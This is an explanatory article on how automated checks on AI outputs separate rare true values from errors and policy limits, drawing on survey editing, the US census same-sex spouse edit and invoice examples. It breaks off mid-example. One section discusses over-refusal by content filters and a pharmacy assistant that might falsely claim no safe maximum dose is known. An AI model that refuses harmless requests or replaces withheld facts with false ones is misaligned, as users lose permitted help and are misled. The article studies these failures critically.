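# Telling genuine rare facts from errors in automated checks on AI outputs

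## What a plausibility check can and cannot know

Automated checks on AI systems are programs that compare a system's output with a set of expectations and mark, or flag, whatever does not fit. Companies use them on systems that read documents, fill databases, answer customers or carry out tasks on a computer. A validator checks each output before anyone uses it. A monitor watches a running system's outputs or actions and raises alerts. With either kind of check, somebody then has to decide what each flag means.

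Many of these tests are plausibility checks, which test whether a value is possible or likely without access to the true value. The true value is usually unavailable because a company that already had the right figures would have no reason to make an AI system produce them. The check has to rely on indirect knowledge, such as how the numbers on a document relate to each other or what range such numbers usually fall in, so it can reject a true value or accept a false one.

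*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026), a paper on AI in business software, describes a validator for amounts that a model has read from a document. It scores each amount on whether it appears in the document, is next to the right label (such as "Amount Due:"), has a valid format and falls in a plausible range. It then tests whether the line items add up to the subtotal and whether tax and total reconcile. The first two checks compare the amount with the document, while the range test and the sums rely only on expectations.

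### The same problem in censuses and surveys

Census and survey offices have worked with this limitation for decades. People misread questions, guess and mistype, and an office cannot visit every household or firm to find out what is true. Its staff therefore review the answers for signs of error and adjust them. They call this data editing, and they call the rules they use edit rules, or edits.

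Dania Ferguson of the US Department of Agriculture, writing in the United Nations' *Statistical Data Editing* (1994), sorted these rules by how much data they use. A range check uses a single answer, such as an age, which must be above 0 and below 120. Other rules compare answers on the same form, so that the acres of a farm's fields must add up to the farm's total acres. Wider rules compare the members of a household with the household's total, or one form with all the others and with past years. In *Data Validation* (2020), van der Loo and de Jonge, statisticians at Statistics Netherlands, turned this ordering into five formal levels, based on whether a rule needs one or several variables, units, times of measurement and types of unit. The levels matter because a rule can only reject a value that conflicts with the information the rule uses.

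*The editing of statistical data* (De Waal, Pannekoek and Scholtus, 2011) describes two steps that follow the detection of an error. The first, error localisation, is deciding which value is wrong when a rule involves several. For example, if a firm's reported profit does not equal its turnover minus its costs, the check does not show which of the three figures is wrong. The second step, imputation, replaces the rejected value with an estimate. The whole process is expensive. Mark Pierzchala, in the same United Nations volume, cites an estimate that editing took 20 to 40 percent of the budget of periodic surveys at Statistics Sweden.

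Survey offices separate two kinds of rule. A hard rule, which they call a hard or fatal edit, must hold for every correct value. For example, de Waal and colleagues require a firm's total costs to equal the sum of its personnel, capital, transport and other costs. A soft rule, or query edit, usually holds for correct values, so a violation is only a reason to question the value. Their example is that a firm's turnover per employee should not exceed ten times the previous year's figure.

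The difference lies in where the rule comes from. 

Statistics Canada's quality guidelines distinguish between checks that follow directly from concepts and definitions and checks that are "more empirical in nature". A check that total costs equal the sum of their parts is the first kind, because that is what "total" means. A limit on growth is the second kind, because it is based on what firms have done so far, and a firm may really grow faster than any has before.

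Checks on AI outputs also need a third kind of rule, the policy rule, which governs what a system may output or do whether or not the content is true. For example, OpenPeppol, the association behind a European specification for electronic invoices, publishes a validation rule that warns against printing a full payment card number on an invoice, even if the number is correct. The rule allows at most the first six and last four digits.

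### One invoice system and three kinds of flag

Suppose a company uses an AI system to read its suppliers' invoices. The system extracts the quantity, unit price, net amount, tax, total, date and bank account from each invoice and proposes a payment. A validator tests these values before the company pays. A normal invoice from one supplier is for 50 cartons at €8 each, which comes to €400 net, €80 tax and €480 in total.

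One month the system reports a total of €840, with the net amount and tax unchanged, so the three figures cannot all be right. OpenPeppol's rule *BR-CO-15*, labelled "fatal", catches the error because it requires the total to equal the net amount plus the tax, rounded to two decimals. The rule alone does not show that the total is wrong, since a net amount of €700 and tax of €140 would also make €840. But 50 cartons at €8 come to €400, so the net amount has independent support and the total does not. The fix is to reread the invoice and correct the figure.

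Later the company launches a product and orders 2,000 cartons. The supplier bills €16,000 net plus €3,200 tax, a total of €19,200, or 40 times its usual amount. The system reads all of it correctly. The total is a rare truth, meaning a correct value that looks unlikely. A soft rule that compares each total with the supplier's past invoices will flag it wherever the company has set the bound. If the validator then replaced the total with the usual €480, the company would underpay by €18,720.

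The validator cannot distinguish the genuine large order from a misreading by the amounts alone. Suppose the supplier had billed 20 cartons for €160.00 net, €32.00 tax and €192.00 in total, and the system had dropped every decimal point. The amounts would become €16,000, €3,200 and €19,200, the same as on the genuine order, and they would still add up. A unit price of €800 per carton would strongly suggest an error, if the validator has a rule for unit prices. Otherwise, somebody has to check the purchase order or call the person who placed it.

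A different supplier leases machinery to the company and bills €30,000 every quarter. The system reads the invoice correctly, and the amount is usual. But company policy requires a manager's approval for any payment above €25,000, so the validator should hold the payment without changing the amount.

| Flagged value | Rule it breaks | What is true | What the flag calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total of €840 on €400 net and €80 tax | Hard rule: total = net + tax | At least one figure is wrong | Correct: read the invoice again |
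| Total of €19,200, 40 times the usual amount | Soft rule: near the supplier's past amounts | The figure is right, but the validator cannot establish that | Ask: compare with the order, and keep the figure meanwhile |
| Payment of €30,000 | Policy rule: approval above €25,000 | The figure is right | Withhold: hold the payment until a manager approves |

One value can break several rules. If the approval limit were €15,000, the large carton order would be both unusual and disallowed, and it would still need approval even if the amount were proven correct.

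### Errors and error indicators

*A Catalog of Data Errors* (Bhadauria, Harmouch and colleagues, 2026), a survey of database errors, has useful terms for describing what a flag establishes. It defines 35 types of problem in tables of data and divides them into data errors and error indicators. A data error is a mismatch between what a database should record about some real thing and what it does record. An error indicator is a pattern that suggests an error, but someone must judge whether it is one.

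In their notation, *M(e)* is the real-world value for cell *e* in a table, and the stored value is an error when it differs from *M(e)*. Van der Loo and de Jonge define a validation rule as a function that takes a data set and returns true or false. Because the function's input does not include *M*, a plausibility check can compute indicators, but getting from an indicator to an error takes reasoning or evidence from elsewhere.

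Outliers, values far from the rest of their group, can indicate errors, but they can also be correct. Bhadauria and colleagues illustrate this with a small employee table in which most salaries lie between 40,000 and 80,000 and one is 205,000. They flag that salary for investigation, but their table of true values confirms it as the salary of the head of security. The same record does contain an error, because it places the head of security in department 10 instead of 30. A range check would flag the correct salary but miss this error, since department 10 exists. A rule that ties roles to departments would catch it.

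The catalog also classes rule violations as indicators, but survey practice seems to disagree. *Fatal edit*, a glossary entry from the UN regional commission ESCWA, defines such a rule as one that identifies errors "with certainty", such as a code for a nonexistent Canadian province. Both positions are defensible. If a total must equal net plus tax and does not, something must be wrong. But that certainty depends on the rule being right for every genuine document, and genuine documents do not always follow accounting definitions.

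For *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents*, Hemmer, Coustaty and colleagues (2025) relabelled two public collections of receipts. An annotator corrected the labels by hand wherever an arithmetic rule, with a tolerance of 0.5 percent, failed. After this, 3.5 percent of the documents in one collection and 4.5 percent in the other still broke at least one rule. The most common cause was confusing decimal points with commas. Some documents had a structure that the rules did not cover, others had lost figures to cropping or fading, and a small but noticeable number of receipts added up wrongly.

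A reading system can therefore report exactly what is on the paper and still break a hard rule. In the invoice example, if the supplier printed a total of €840 under amounts of €400 and €80, rereading the invoice will only confirm the printed total. The supplier made the mistake and has to correct it. A hard flag is very strong evidence of an error, but weaker evidence that the AI system made it.

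An outlier is much weaker evidence of error. Statistics Canada calls outlying data a "warning sign of potential errors", and it reports that often as few as 20 to 30 percent of query flags point to true errors. A policy flag is not evidence of error. For example, one legal violation in the catalog is using contact details for advertising when employees gave them for emergencies, and every phone number on that marketing list may be correct.

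### Errors that look ordinary

Some errors leave no sign that a plausibility check could detect. Bhadauria and colleagues give the example of a salary recorded as 10,000 when the true figure is 54,000, where both are possible salaries. They also describe salaries entered in dollars in a column meant for euros, where each number is still plausible, and a placeholder tax number, 12 345 678 901, that has the right format but belongs to nobody.

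AI systems that read documents make the same sort of mistake. *OCR or Not?* (2026), a study of document extraction, describes a model that returned 8 as the item number on an invoice line when the correct number was 1. The study gives as the likely cause that the text extracted from the page had put the item number next to the quantity. An item number of 8 is plausible. If the 8 was the quantity, it also appeared on the page, so it would pass the test that Hemmer and colleagues use against invented values, which requires each extracted value to appear word for word in the document's text. Models can also make figures up. *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to collect solar cell data from papers. It includes automated validation partly because the models occasionally invent "plausible-looking numbers".

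In the carton example, suppose the supplier sends one file that contains this month's invoice, for 50 cartons, and a copy of an older one for 60. The system reads the older page and reports €480 net, €96 tax and €576 in total. The sums are correct, the amount is close to the usual one, the bank account is right, and the payment is far below the approval limit, so no rule about what is possible, likely or permitted will stop the payment. A comparison with the purchase order would, because the order contains a fact that the invoice values do not.

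Statisticians have tried to catch a few more errors by looking for "inliers", which Ferguson, in the United Nations volume, describes as values that lie within the limits but look suspect because they change too little. The US Department of Agriculture applied such a test to weekly slaughter weights. The number of hogs may stay steady from week to week, but their total weight should vary, so a figure that barely moves may be last week's figure carried forward. The test catches only this kind of error and would miss the 60 cartons.

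Statistics Canada warns that edits cannot detect small, systematic errors that respondents report consistently in repeated surveys, and that "tightening" the edits is not the solution. For example, if a system that reads invoices always takes the delivery date for the invoice date on one supplier's form, every date is a few days off, including the past dates that the validator compares new ones against. Narrower limits would flag more of the genuine exceptions but still accept the wrong dates, which fall in the middle of the accepted range.

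For the same reason, a high pass rate does not measure accuracy. In *Information Extraction From Fiscal Documents Using LLMs*, Aggarwal, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) had a language model read seven volumes of budget tables from the Indian state of Karnataka. They had no correct version to compare with, so they tested whether the extracted figures agreed with each other. Of 2,311 checks, 1,952 (84 percent) passed. The pass rate depended heavily on the kind of check. About 80 percent of the sums matched their printed totals, while about 96 percent of the checks comparing the same total in two tables passed. A sum over many cells fails if a single cell is wrong, so the share of correct cells may well be higher than 84 percent. It may also be lower than the passes suggest, because two mistakes can cancel out and a correct amount can be under the wrong budget heading. The failed checks are still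 useful because they show which page and row someone should look at.

Passing a check is the weakest evidence that data are correct when software has changed the data to make them pass. In *An Integrated Framework for Rule-Based Data Editing*, a study from Italy's statistical office, Massoli (2026) applied an automatic correction procedure to 10,158 household survey records that broke at least one rule. Afterwards, 10,146 of them satisfied every rule. The procedure had changed 29,085 cells. Of these, 24,218 had been blank, and it filled them using answers from households whose records were already consistent. Massoli states that the final checks establish compliance with the rules "rather than agreement with independently known true values". The filled-in values are likely to look ordinary because they come from ordinary records, and if one is wrong, the rules that prompted the change can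 no longer detect it.

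## Separating rules of fact from rules of policy

The person who writes a rule has to specify why it exists, because a validator can test values without that information, but the reason determines what should happen to a value that breaks the rule. If a program treats an approval limit as a fact about invoices, it will change accurate amounts that exceed the limit. Managers will be able to approve totals that cannot be right if the program treats arithmetic as a company preference.

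### Three tests for a rule

Three questions can separate most rules of fact from rules of policy. Could an honest, accurate report break the rule? Who has the authority to change it? Does a violation show that the value is false, or only that the company may not use it? The answers differ among the rules in the invoice example.

| Rule | Could an accurate report break it? | Who can change it? | What does a violation show? |
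|---|---|---|---|
| Total = net + tax | No, if the invoice uses these terms in their usual sense | Nobody at the company, because the rule follows from what "total" means | At least one figure is wrong |
| Total is near the supplier's past amounts | Yes | Whoever sets the bound, using evidence | The amount is unusual |
| Payments above €25,000 need approval | Yes | The company's managers | Nobody may pay it yet |

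An accurate report can break both the soft rule and the approval limit, so we need the question about authority to tell them apart. The company can move the bound on unusual totals to fit the evidence, since a year of invoices may show that it was in the wrong place. Managers set the approval limit, and no invoice can prove it mistaken. If they raise it to €40,000, the €30,000 lease payment no longer raises a flag, although nothing about the lease has changed.

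Rules that come from law are easy to misclassify because they often look like definitions. De Waal and colleagues include, as an example of an edit, a rule that anyone under 15 is unmarried. Where the law forbids marriage under 15, nearly every record will satisfy the rule, and most violations will probably be wrong ages. But people break laws, so a few violations may be real child marriages. An office that changed the marital status in all these records to "unmarried" would erase the evidence that the law was being broken.

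Laws also change, so a rule that accepts every accurate report this year may reject some next year if the software isn't updated.

### How the US census treated same-sex spouses

This happened in the US census. The form has questions about each person's sex and relationship to the householder, usually the person who fills out the form. Since 1990 the answer choices for relationship have included "unmarried partner" as well as "husband/wife". A same-sex couple who chose "husband/wife" broke a rule in the Census Bureau's editing software.

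Black, Gates and colleagues (2007) report in *The Measurement of Same-Sex Unmarried Partner Couples in the 2000 U.S. Census* that in 1990 the Census Bureau treated two spouses of the same sex as a logical contradiction. It usually kept the relationship and changed one partner's sex, so two married women were recorded as a married man and woman. Black and colleagues think this probably led to an undercount of gay and lesbian couples.

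In 2000 the Bureau instead kept both partners' sex as reported and changed "husband/wife" to "unmarried partner". Two of its researchers later used internal files to count the changes (O'Connell and Lofquist 2009, *Counting Same-sex Couples*). Of the 594,000 same-sex couples in the published total, 253,000 (43 percent) had first reported themselves as spouses.

Outside researchers could not tell which couples' answers the Bureau had changed. The public data files flagged values that the Bureau had "allocated", or filled in. But O'Connell and Gooding explain in *Editing Unmarried Couples in Census Bureau Data* that the Bureau classed this change as a consistency assignment and recorded it as "Not allocated". The files contained only the edited answers, so a couple who had written "husband/wife" looked the same as a couple who had written "unmarried partner".

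The Bureau already had evidence that the two groups differed. Fields and Clark (1999), in *Unbinding the Ties*, examined unedited answers from a 1998 rehearsal for the census. At the California site, 50 to 60 percent of the same-sex couples who reported being married had children living with them, compared with 8 to 20 percent of those who reported being unmarried partners. After the edit, former "spouses" would make up about 30 percent of the combined category in California and 70 percent in South Carolina. Fields and Clark concluded that combining the groups distorted the picture of both.

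Part of the difference probably arose because some opposite-sex married couples ticked the same box for sex by mistake and so looked like same-sex married couples. Such mistakes are rare, but the country had more than 54 million opposite-sex married couples, so even a small error rate could add many false cases to a small group.

Black and colleagues looked for these couples through a second question, on marital status, which one household in six received. The Bureau also changed the answer when unmarried partners were reported as "currently married", but it flagged those changes. In the public census file, 23.2 percent of male same-sex couples had children living with them. Among couples whose marital status the Bureau had not changed, the share was 8.3 percent, close to the 9.4 percent in a survey whose interviewers had to ask again about sex when two people of the same sex reported being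 married. From comparisons like these, they estimated that over 40 percent of the "same-sex unmarried partners" in the 2000 census were probably opposite-sex couples.

O'Connell and Gooding objected that the Bureau could change marital status for other reasons, such as a blank answer, and that some couples who called themselves spouses had made no mistake. The first objection is weaker than it looks, because an internal Bureau analysis cited by Black and colleagues found that 90 percent of the couples with both flags had gone from "husband/wife" to "unmarried partner". The second is important because even a perfect record of the edit would show only which answers the Bureau changed, not which of them had been wrong.

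O'Connell and Lofquist tried to separate the reasons couples recorded as same-sex reported being spouses, using the 2007 American Community Survey, a large yearly survey by the Bureau. That year 45 percent of these couples did so. By the researchers' rough estimate, 2 percent of all couples recorded as same-sex had legally married, and 9 percent were in civil unions or registered partnerships. Another 16 percent were opposite-sex couples with a mistake in the answer on sex, and the remaining 19 percent considered themselves married without any legal status.

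The same flag therefore covered mistakes, honest answers to an ambiguous question and legally accurate answers, so no single replacement could be right for all of them. The 1990 edit could repair a wrong tick, but it recorded a false sex for one partner in real same-sex couples. The 2000 edit still counted those couples as same-sex, but it recorded a married man and woman with one wrong tick as an unmarried same-sex couple.

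### The Bureau's reasons and its critics

The Bureau had several reasons for the 2000 edit. One was factual. People report their sex more reliably than almost anything else on the form, so if one of the two answers had to change, relationship was more likely to be wrong. Another was that no state issued marriage licences to same-sex couples in 2000. O'Connell and Lofquist describe "unmarried partner" as an attempt to preserve what couples had meant, since the usual method of filling in a relationship from age and sex could have recorded them as roommates or siblings.

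Fields and Clark also mention practical reasons. Some tables, such as those showing how many children wives had borne, were based on the assumption that every male householder's spouse was a woman. The Bureau also wanted the numbers of husbands and wives to match.

The remaining reason was legal. The Defense of Marriage Act of 1996 defined "marriage" in federal law as "only a legal union between one man and one woman", and the Bureau took this to bind its statistics as well. In 2008 its director, Steven Murdock, told the Los Angeles Times, "We are restricted by it" (*Census won’t count gay marriages*). David Lloyd, a regional census official, said of the 2000 edit, "The software was based on policy" (Lawrence Journal-World, *Census Bureau to count gay couples for first time*).

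By then the edit was changing accurate answers. Massachusetts had been marrying same-sex couples since May 2004, and the Bureau still planned to record them as unmarried in 2010. O'Connell, who led the Bureau's work on family statistics, defended the plan in a statement that Metro Weekly reprinted. "We're not destroying data; we are keeping that data," he said, adding that the Bureau was publishing it the same way other federal agencies did.

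Critics replied that reporting an answer does not grant anyone a legal status. Members of the U.S. Congress (2009) wrote that the Bureau's main aim should be to "collect data and report it, not collect data and alter it". The mayor and council speaker of the City of New York (2009) argued that local officials needed to know how many couples reported each relationship, and warned that the policy could discourage people from taking part. Judith Schaeffer of the Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group, made a narrower argument about the law's wording in *Will Married Same-Sex Couples be “Edited” Out of the 2010 Census*. Schaeffer pointed out that the act governed how to interpret federal laws and regulations, and that counting answers on a form does not involve interpreting either.

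In *Census 2010 LGBT Basics*, the demographer Gary Gates (2009) offered a way to satisfy both sides. He wrote that, under another reading of the act, the Bureau could report same-sex spouses as long as it acknowledged that federal law did not recognise their marriages. Readers would then have seen both what the couples had answered and what the law recognised.

In 2009, government lawyers agreed with the critics that the act did not require the edit. Their legal opinion, which Schaeffer quotes in *Just the Facts, M’am*, concluded that the Secretary of Commerce had "the discretion to report statistical data" as people had provided it. But the Bureau said it was too late to change the processing for 2010, so it made the edit again and promised separate counts of the original answers.

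O'Connell and Feliz (2011) published those counts in *Same-sex Couple Household Statistics from the 2010 Census* with a strong caution, because they estimated that 62 percent of the couples reported as same-sex spouses were really opposite-sex couples.

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Same-Sex Married Couples Edit Change in 2013 ACS PUMS Files* describes a code in the 2012 American Community Survey file, "Spouse changed to unmarried partner", that let researchers see the edit. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down part of the Defense of Marriage Act, and the Bureau began keeping the original answer in the survey. The Bureau's *The Evolution of Data Collection for Same-Sex Married Couple Households* reports that its other surveys followed between 2014 and 2019.

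| Data | What the Bureau did when same-sex couples answered "husband/wife" | What users of the public data saw |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 census | Usually changed one partner's sex | A married man and woman |
| 2000 census | Changed the relationship | An unmarried couple, marked "Not allocated" |
| 2010 census | Changed the relationship | An unmarried couple, with separate totals for reported spouses from 2011 |
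| 2012 American Community Survey | Changed the relationship | An unmarried couple, with a code for the change |
| American Community Survey from 2013, and 2020 census | Kept the answer | A married same-sex couple |

Dropping the policy rule did not remove the wrongly ticked boxes, which needed a separate check. In 2019 the American Community Survey introduced separate answers for same-sex and opposite-sex spouses. Its electronic forms also began asking people to confirm their answers when sex and relationship conflicted. If the conflict remained, the Census Bureau used first names as evidence where it could.

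Walker, Kreider and Taylor (2022), in *Implementation of the Revised Relationship to Householder Item*, measured the share of same-sex married couples in which at least one partner's first name suggested that the wrong box for sex had been ticked. It fell from 44.0 percent in 2013 to 19.2 percent in 2018 and 3.2 percent in 2019. The researchers attribute the fall before 2019, which the new question cannot explain, mainly to more people answering online, where the form could already query an unusual answer.

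### Withhold, redirect or label

When a policy rule applies, the system should withhold the value, send it to someone with the authority to decide, or label it with the restriction that applies. It should never replace the value with a different fact.

Masking a card number, as the OpenPeppol rule from the previous section requires, is a form of withholding. If a program prints the last four digits and uses asterisks for the rest, nobody will mistake the result for a full number. If it uses zeros instead, it produces a different number, which another program may store and use. The same distinction applies to the census. The Bureau could have left the relationship out of its tables or published it with Gates's note. Instead, it changed the answer to "unmarried partner", which was false for a couple married in Massachusetts.

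When a policy changes, values that were withheld or labelled can be updated at once, but rewritten values have to be found first. Rewriting can also lead people who analyse the data to mistake the policy's effect for a fact about the world. For example, someone who compared the 1990 and 2000 censuses could have seen a rise in same-sex couples that came partly from the new editing rule.

O'Connell points out that the Bureau kept the original answers. This is a valid defence, because it made the 2009 count of the edits possible. But keeping the raw values protects the organisation that holds them and does little for a user who receives only the edited file, with no sign that anything changed.

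Labels can be simple. A U.S. Census Bureau brief from the years when the edit was still in force has a category called "Reported as spouse", which it defines as people the Bureau edited to "unmarried partner". Readers can see what the couples answered without the brief making any claim about whether they were legally married.

### Separate codes for unknown, zero and withheld

A system that withholds a value has to put something in its place. Many programs use a blank or a zero for this, but both already have other meanings. Statistics Netherlands prints a key to its table symbols at the front of its publications, including the paper by de Waal and colleagues, and the key keeps the cases apart:

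| Symbol | Meaning at Statistics Netherlands | Equivalent in the invoice system |
|---|---|---|
| . | Data not available | The tax amount is on a page that the system could not read |
| x | Publication prohibited because the figure is confidential | The system read the bank account but may not show it to this user |
| – | Nil, or less than half of the unit used | The invoice shows a discount of zero |
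| blank | Not applicable | The invoice has no foreign currency, so it has no exchange rate |
| * | Provisional figure | The system read the total, but nobody has checked it yet |

These symbols are for readers of printed tables. In a database, it is safer to store a value and its status in separate fields, because a program that adds up a column may ignore a symbol or stop when it reaches one.

The distinction affects even simple calculations. Suppose a report covers four invoices. Two are for €400 and €600, the third is for €30,000 but confidential, and the fourth is unreadable. If the system writes zero for the last two, the total is €1,000 and the average is €250. Both are wrong, and nothing in the report shows it. With separate codes, the report can show a total of €1,000 for two invoices, with one amount withheld and one unknown. Someone with permission can then add the withheld amount,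 while the unreadable invoice needs a new scan.

A code for "withheld" can itself disclose information. If an assistant for managers answers "withheld" about one employee's medical leave and "none" about everyone else's, it reveals that the employee took leave. It is safer to withhold the whole category, even where there is nothing to hide. Totals can also reveal confidential values. If the report gave the combined value of the three readable invoices as €31,000, anyone could subtract €1,000 and recover the confidential amount.

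### Approval limits and private data

The same principle applies when an AI agent's action would exceed a limit. If an agent proposes the €30,000 lease payment and the validator cuts it to €25,000 instead of holding it, the payment will satisfy the rule but leave the company €5,000 short on a valid bill.

The validator's message to the agent should also distinguish errors of fact from policy limits. If the message is only "invalid amount", the agent may reasonably treat the figure as a misreading of the invoice and look for a smaller one. "Amount accepted, approval required" gives it no reason to change the figure. Logging the two messages separately also helps the company, because a rise in invalid amounts suggests a reading problem, while a rise in approval requests may only mean larger purchases.

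With private data, the usual temptation is to present a withheld value as unknown. If a customer asks for an employee's home address, an assistant can truthfully say "I can't share that." Saying "We have no address on file" would be false if the company has one, and it could mislead a colleague who needs the address for a legitimate reason, such as sending tax forms. If even the existence of a record is sensitive, the assistant can give the same refusal whether or not a record exists.

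### Filters that refuse harmless content

Content filters are harder to design than approval limits. Comparing €30,000 with €25,000 takes no judgement, but whether a text breaks a policy on dangerous content is often debatable. Companies use classifiers for this, which are models trained to sort text into allowed and disallowed. A classifier can misapply the policy and block an answer that is both true and permitted.

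Suppose a pharmacy's assistant correctly states the largest safe daily dose of a painkiller, and a filter meant to prevent self-harm blocks the answer. If the assistant then tells the user that no maximum dose is known, the filter has caused a false and dangerous statement. The assistant could instead say that it cannot answer here and refer the user to the pharmacist, which would withhold the fact without contradicting it.

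Researchers call the refusal of harmless requests over-refusal. They can measure it by testing models on requests that look harmful but are not. *OR-Bench*, which Justin Cui and colleagues presented at a machine learning conference in 2025, has 80,000 such prompts in ten categories, including about 1,000 that strong models often refuse. It also has 600 truly harmful prompts, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by answering everything. The team tested 32 models, and those that refused more of the harmful prompts generally refused more of the harmless ones too.

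A benchmark like this is good for comparing models, but it cannot show how often ordinary users encounter false alarms, since it consists entirely of difficult cases. To measure that, a company has to run the filter on its real traffic. Anthropic did so for *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper on classifiers that screen both user messages and model answers. On a sample of 5,000 conversations, the classifiers raised the share of refusals by 0.38 percentage points. An early prototype had refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic's follow-up paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), reports a refusal rate of 0.05 percent on real traffic for a newer version.

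These rates are low, but they apply to everything that users send. In a service with a million conversations a day, an increase of 0.38 percentage points means about 3,800 more refusals a day, and a rate of 0.05 percent means about 500. Some of those refusals will be correct, because some real requests are harmful, but the rates alone do not show how many. To find out, people have to read a sample of what the filter blocked and judge it against the written policy. They can do this only if the system recorded those answers as withheld by the filter.

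## Writing rules for values that cannot be right

When a value breaks a hard rule, a validator can reject it without human review, so hard rules take little effort to run. But a mistake in a hard rule does more damage than a badly placed soft limit, because the software will reject accurate values and nobody will look at them.

### Codes, sums and combinations

The simplest hard rule is a list of allowed codes. For example, an invoice's currency must be a code from a published list. In a 1976 article reprinted in the United Nations volume, Ivan Fellegi of Statistics Canada and D. Holt of the University of Southampton point out that these checks follow directly from the form and its codes. If a question offers five answers, a sixth must be an error, whatever is true of the person who answered. But the list has to be complete and up to date.

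Other hard rules require sums to balance. An annual business survey typically has about a hundred variables and thirty or more such rules, according to de Waal and colleagues. These rules need a small tolerance because rounding can make correct figures fail to add up. For example, 20 percent tax on a €3.33 item rounds to €0.67, so the tax on three separate lines adds up to €2.01, while 20 percent of the combined €9.99 rounds to €2.00. Each rounded figure is off by at most half a cent, so a tolerance of a few cents is enough for most invoices. A percentage tolerance is riskier, since 0.5 percent would accept a €96 error on the €19,200 carton order.

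The last type rules out combinations of values that contradict each other by definition. A billing period cannot end before it begins, and an invoice marked as exempt from tax cannot charge tax. Fellegi and Holt showed that any rule about coded answers, however complicated, can be broken down into statements that each forbid a combination of values. For example, "If the invoice is exempt, the tax is zero" becomes "exempt and a tax above zero may not occur together". Staff can add, test or remove each statement without reprogramming the rest.

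### Testing whether "impossible" is an assumption

Fellegi and Holt describe a rule as expressing "the judgment of some experts" about which values are unacceptable, and experts can be wrong. Their examples of simple checks include that age should not be negative and that the number of children should be less than 20. A negative age is impossible by definition, but a few parents have had 20 children, so the second check can reject a correct value.

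One way to find such assumptions is to complete the sentence "A correct value cannot break this rule because…". If the reason is arithmetic or the meaning of a word, the rule can be hard. If the reason is a law, a market, a technology or how another program works, the rule depends on something that can change. The next step is to try to describe a true case that would break the rule, and to check a few past violations against the original documents. One genuine exception is enough reason to make the rule soft or narrow it.

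The rule that people under 15 are unmarried, an example Fellegi and Holt used in 1976, fails this test because it depends on marriage law. Laws differ between countries, so a 14-year-old may have married abroad. An office can keep the rule as a soft one. A hard version would have to be weaker, such as that nobody's date of marriage can be earlier than their date of birth.

A rule that the price of oil must be above zero would reject a real price. On 20 April 2020, the May contract for West Texas Intermediate, the main US benchmark for crude oil, settled at minus $37.63 a barrel. The contract was about to expire, and anyone who kept it would have to take delivery when storage was scarce. A negative price looks like a faulty data feed because oil is valuable, but it is possible because a seller can pay a buyer to take the oil.

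The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates such contracts in the US, and its *In the Matter of Interactive Brokers LLC* (2021) describes what went wrong at one broker. The broker's customers held two contracts that settled at the benchmark's price. The broker's market data system rejected the negative prices as errors, so customers could not see them, place orders below zero or enter orders to sell their holdings. The credit system did not receive the prices either, so it overstated the value of these accounts and did not close positions that it would normally have closed.

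The CFTC also found a fault in how the broker calculated deposits. For one of the contracts, customers had to put down $8,462.50 or the contract's full value, whichever was lower. As the price fell towards zero, so did the deposit, and customers could open more than three times as many contracts as the usual deposit would have allowed. This looks like the same assumption in another part of the software, because a buyer's loss is limited to the contract's full value only if the price cannot fall below zero.

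CME Group, which runs the exchange, had published notices on 3, 8 and 15 April warning that prices could go negative. Interactive Brokers had begun testing the necessary changes but had not installed them. It estimated its customers' losses at more than $82.57 million and told the regulator that it had compensated 272 customers. It also paid a $1.75 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

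A company can reduce this risk by recording the reason for each hard rule and naming someone to change the rule when the reason no longer holds. It can also have the software keep and flag rejected values. If the broker's system had done this with the negative price, an employee could have compared it with the exchange's figures.

### Finding the wrong value

When a broken rule involves several values, the program still has to find the wrong one. Most automatic systems for this step, called error localisation, use Fellegi and Holt's principle of changing the fewest values needed to make the record satisfy every rule. This keeps as much of the original data as possible. Fellegi and Holt also argued that if errors are fairly rare, the smallest change is more likely to pick out the wrong values.

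Suppose an AI system reads an invoice as quantity 12, price €40, net amount €480, tax €96 and total €5,760. A program checks these values against three hard rules: quantity times price equals the net amount, net plus tax equals the total, and the tax matches one of the country's rates, say 20 or 5 percent. Only the second rule fails, since €480 and €96 add up to €576. At least one of the three values in that rule must change, so the program tries changing each in turn.

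| Value changed | What it would have to be | Do the other rules still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Net amount | €5,664 | No, because 12 × €40 = €480 |
| Tax | €5,280 | No, because that is 1,100 percent of the net amount |
| Total | €576 | Yes |

Changing the total alone is enough to satisfy the rules, so the program marks the total as wrong. In this case the other values also determine the replacement, €576. Often they don't, and the program has to estimate the replacement.

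The program needs enough rules to narrow the possibilities to one answer. Without the rule on tax rates, a tax of €5,280 would be an equally small change, and the program would have no basis for choosing €576 instead.

Ties can also occur with a full set of rules. Suppose the system reads quantity 12, price €40, net €840, tax €168 and total €1,008. The last three agree with each other, but 12 times €40 is €480. Either a quantity of 21 or a price of €70 would repair the record. To break such ties, statisticians give each value a reliability weight. The program then minimises

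*w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*d*ₙ

where *w* is the weight of a value and *d* is 1 if the value changes and 0 if it does not. If the system often misreads quantities, the company might give quantity a weight of 1 and price a weight of 2, and the program will change the quantity. The Census Bureau reasoned similarly when it kept the reported sex of same-sex spouses and changed their relationship.

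The weights can also reverse the result. If quantity and price each have a weight of 4 and the other values have a weight of 1, the repair with the lowest total weight changes the net amount, tax and total. The weights should therefore be based on a sample of past errors.

The principle works badly when one mistake affects several values. Suppose the correct amounts are €480.00, €96.00 and €576.00, but the system drops the decimal points and reports €48,000, €9,600 and €57,600. The quantity is still 12 and the price is still €40. The smallest change is now to raise the quantity to 1,200 or the price to €4,000, leaving all three wrong amounts in place. De Waal and colleagues therefore recommend first correcting errors with a known cause, such as wrong units, swapped digits or missing minus signs.

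The principle of making the smallest change also needs values that are closely connected. Garcia Rubio and Peirats Cuesta of Spain's statistical institute tested it on survey data with simulated errors, and the United Nations volume includes their results. One variable with strong links to others had 6,504 errors, and the program changed 6,495 of its values. Another variable, linked to only one or two others, had 6,620 errors, but the program changed only 1,832 of its values, and the variable's quality did not improve. The researchers explain that when links are this weak, the smallest change may alter a correct value instead of the wrong one.

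### A reduced tax rate treated as an error

The same method will alter a correct invoice if one of its rules is really an assumption. Suppose the company writes the tax rule as "tax is 20 percent of the net amount", because nearly all its suppliers charge the standard rate. It then buys 12 books at €40 each, which are taxed at 5 percent. The invoice correctly shows €480 net, €24 tax and €504 in total.

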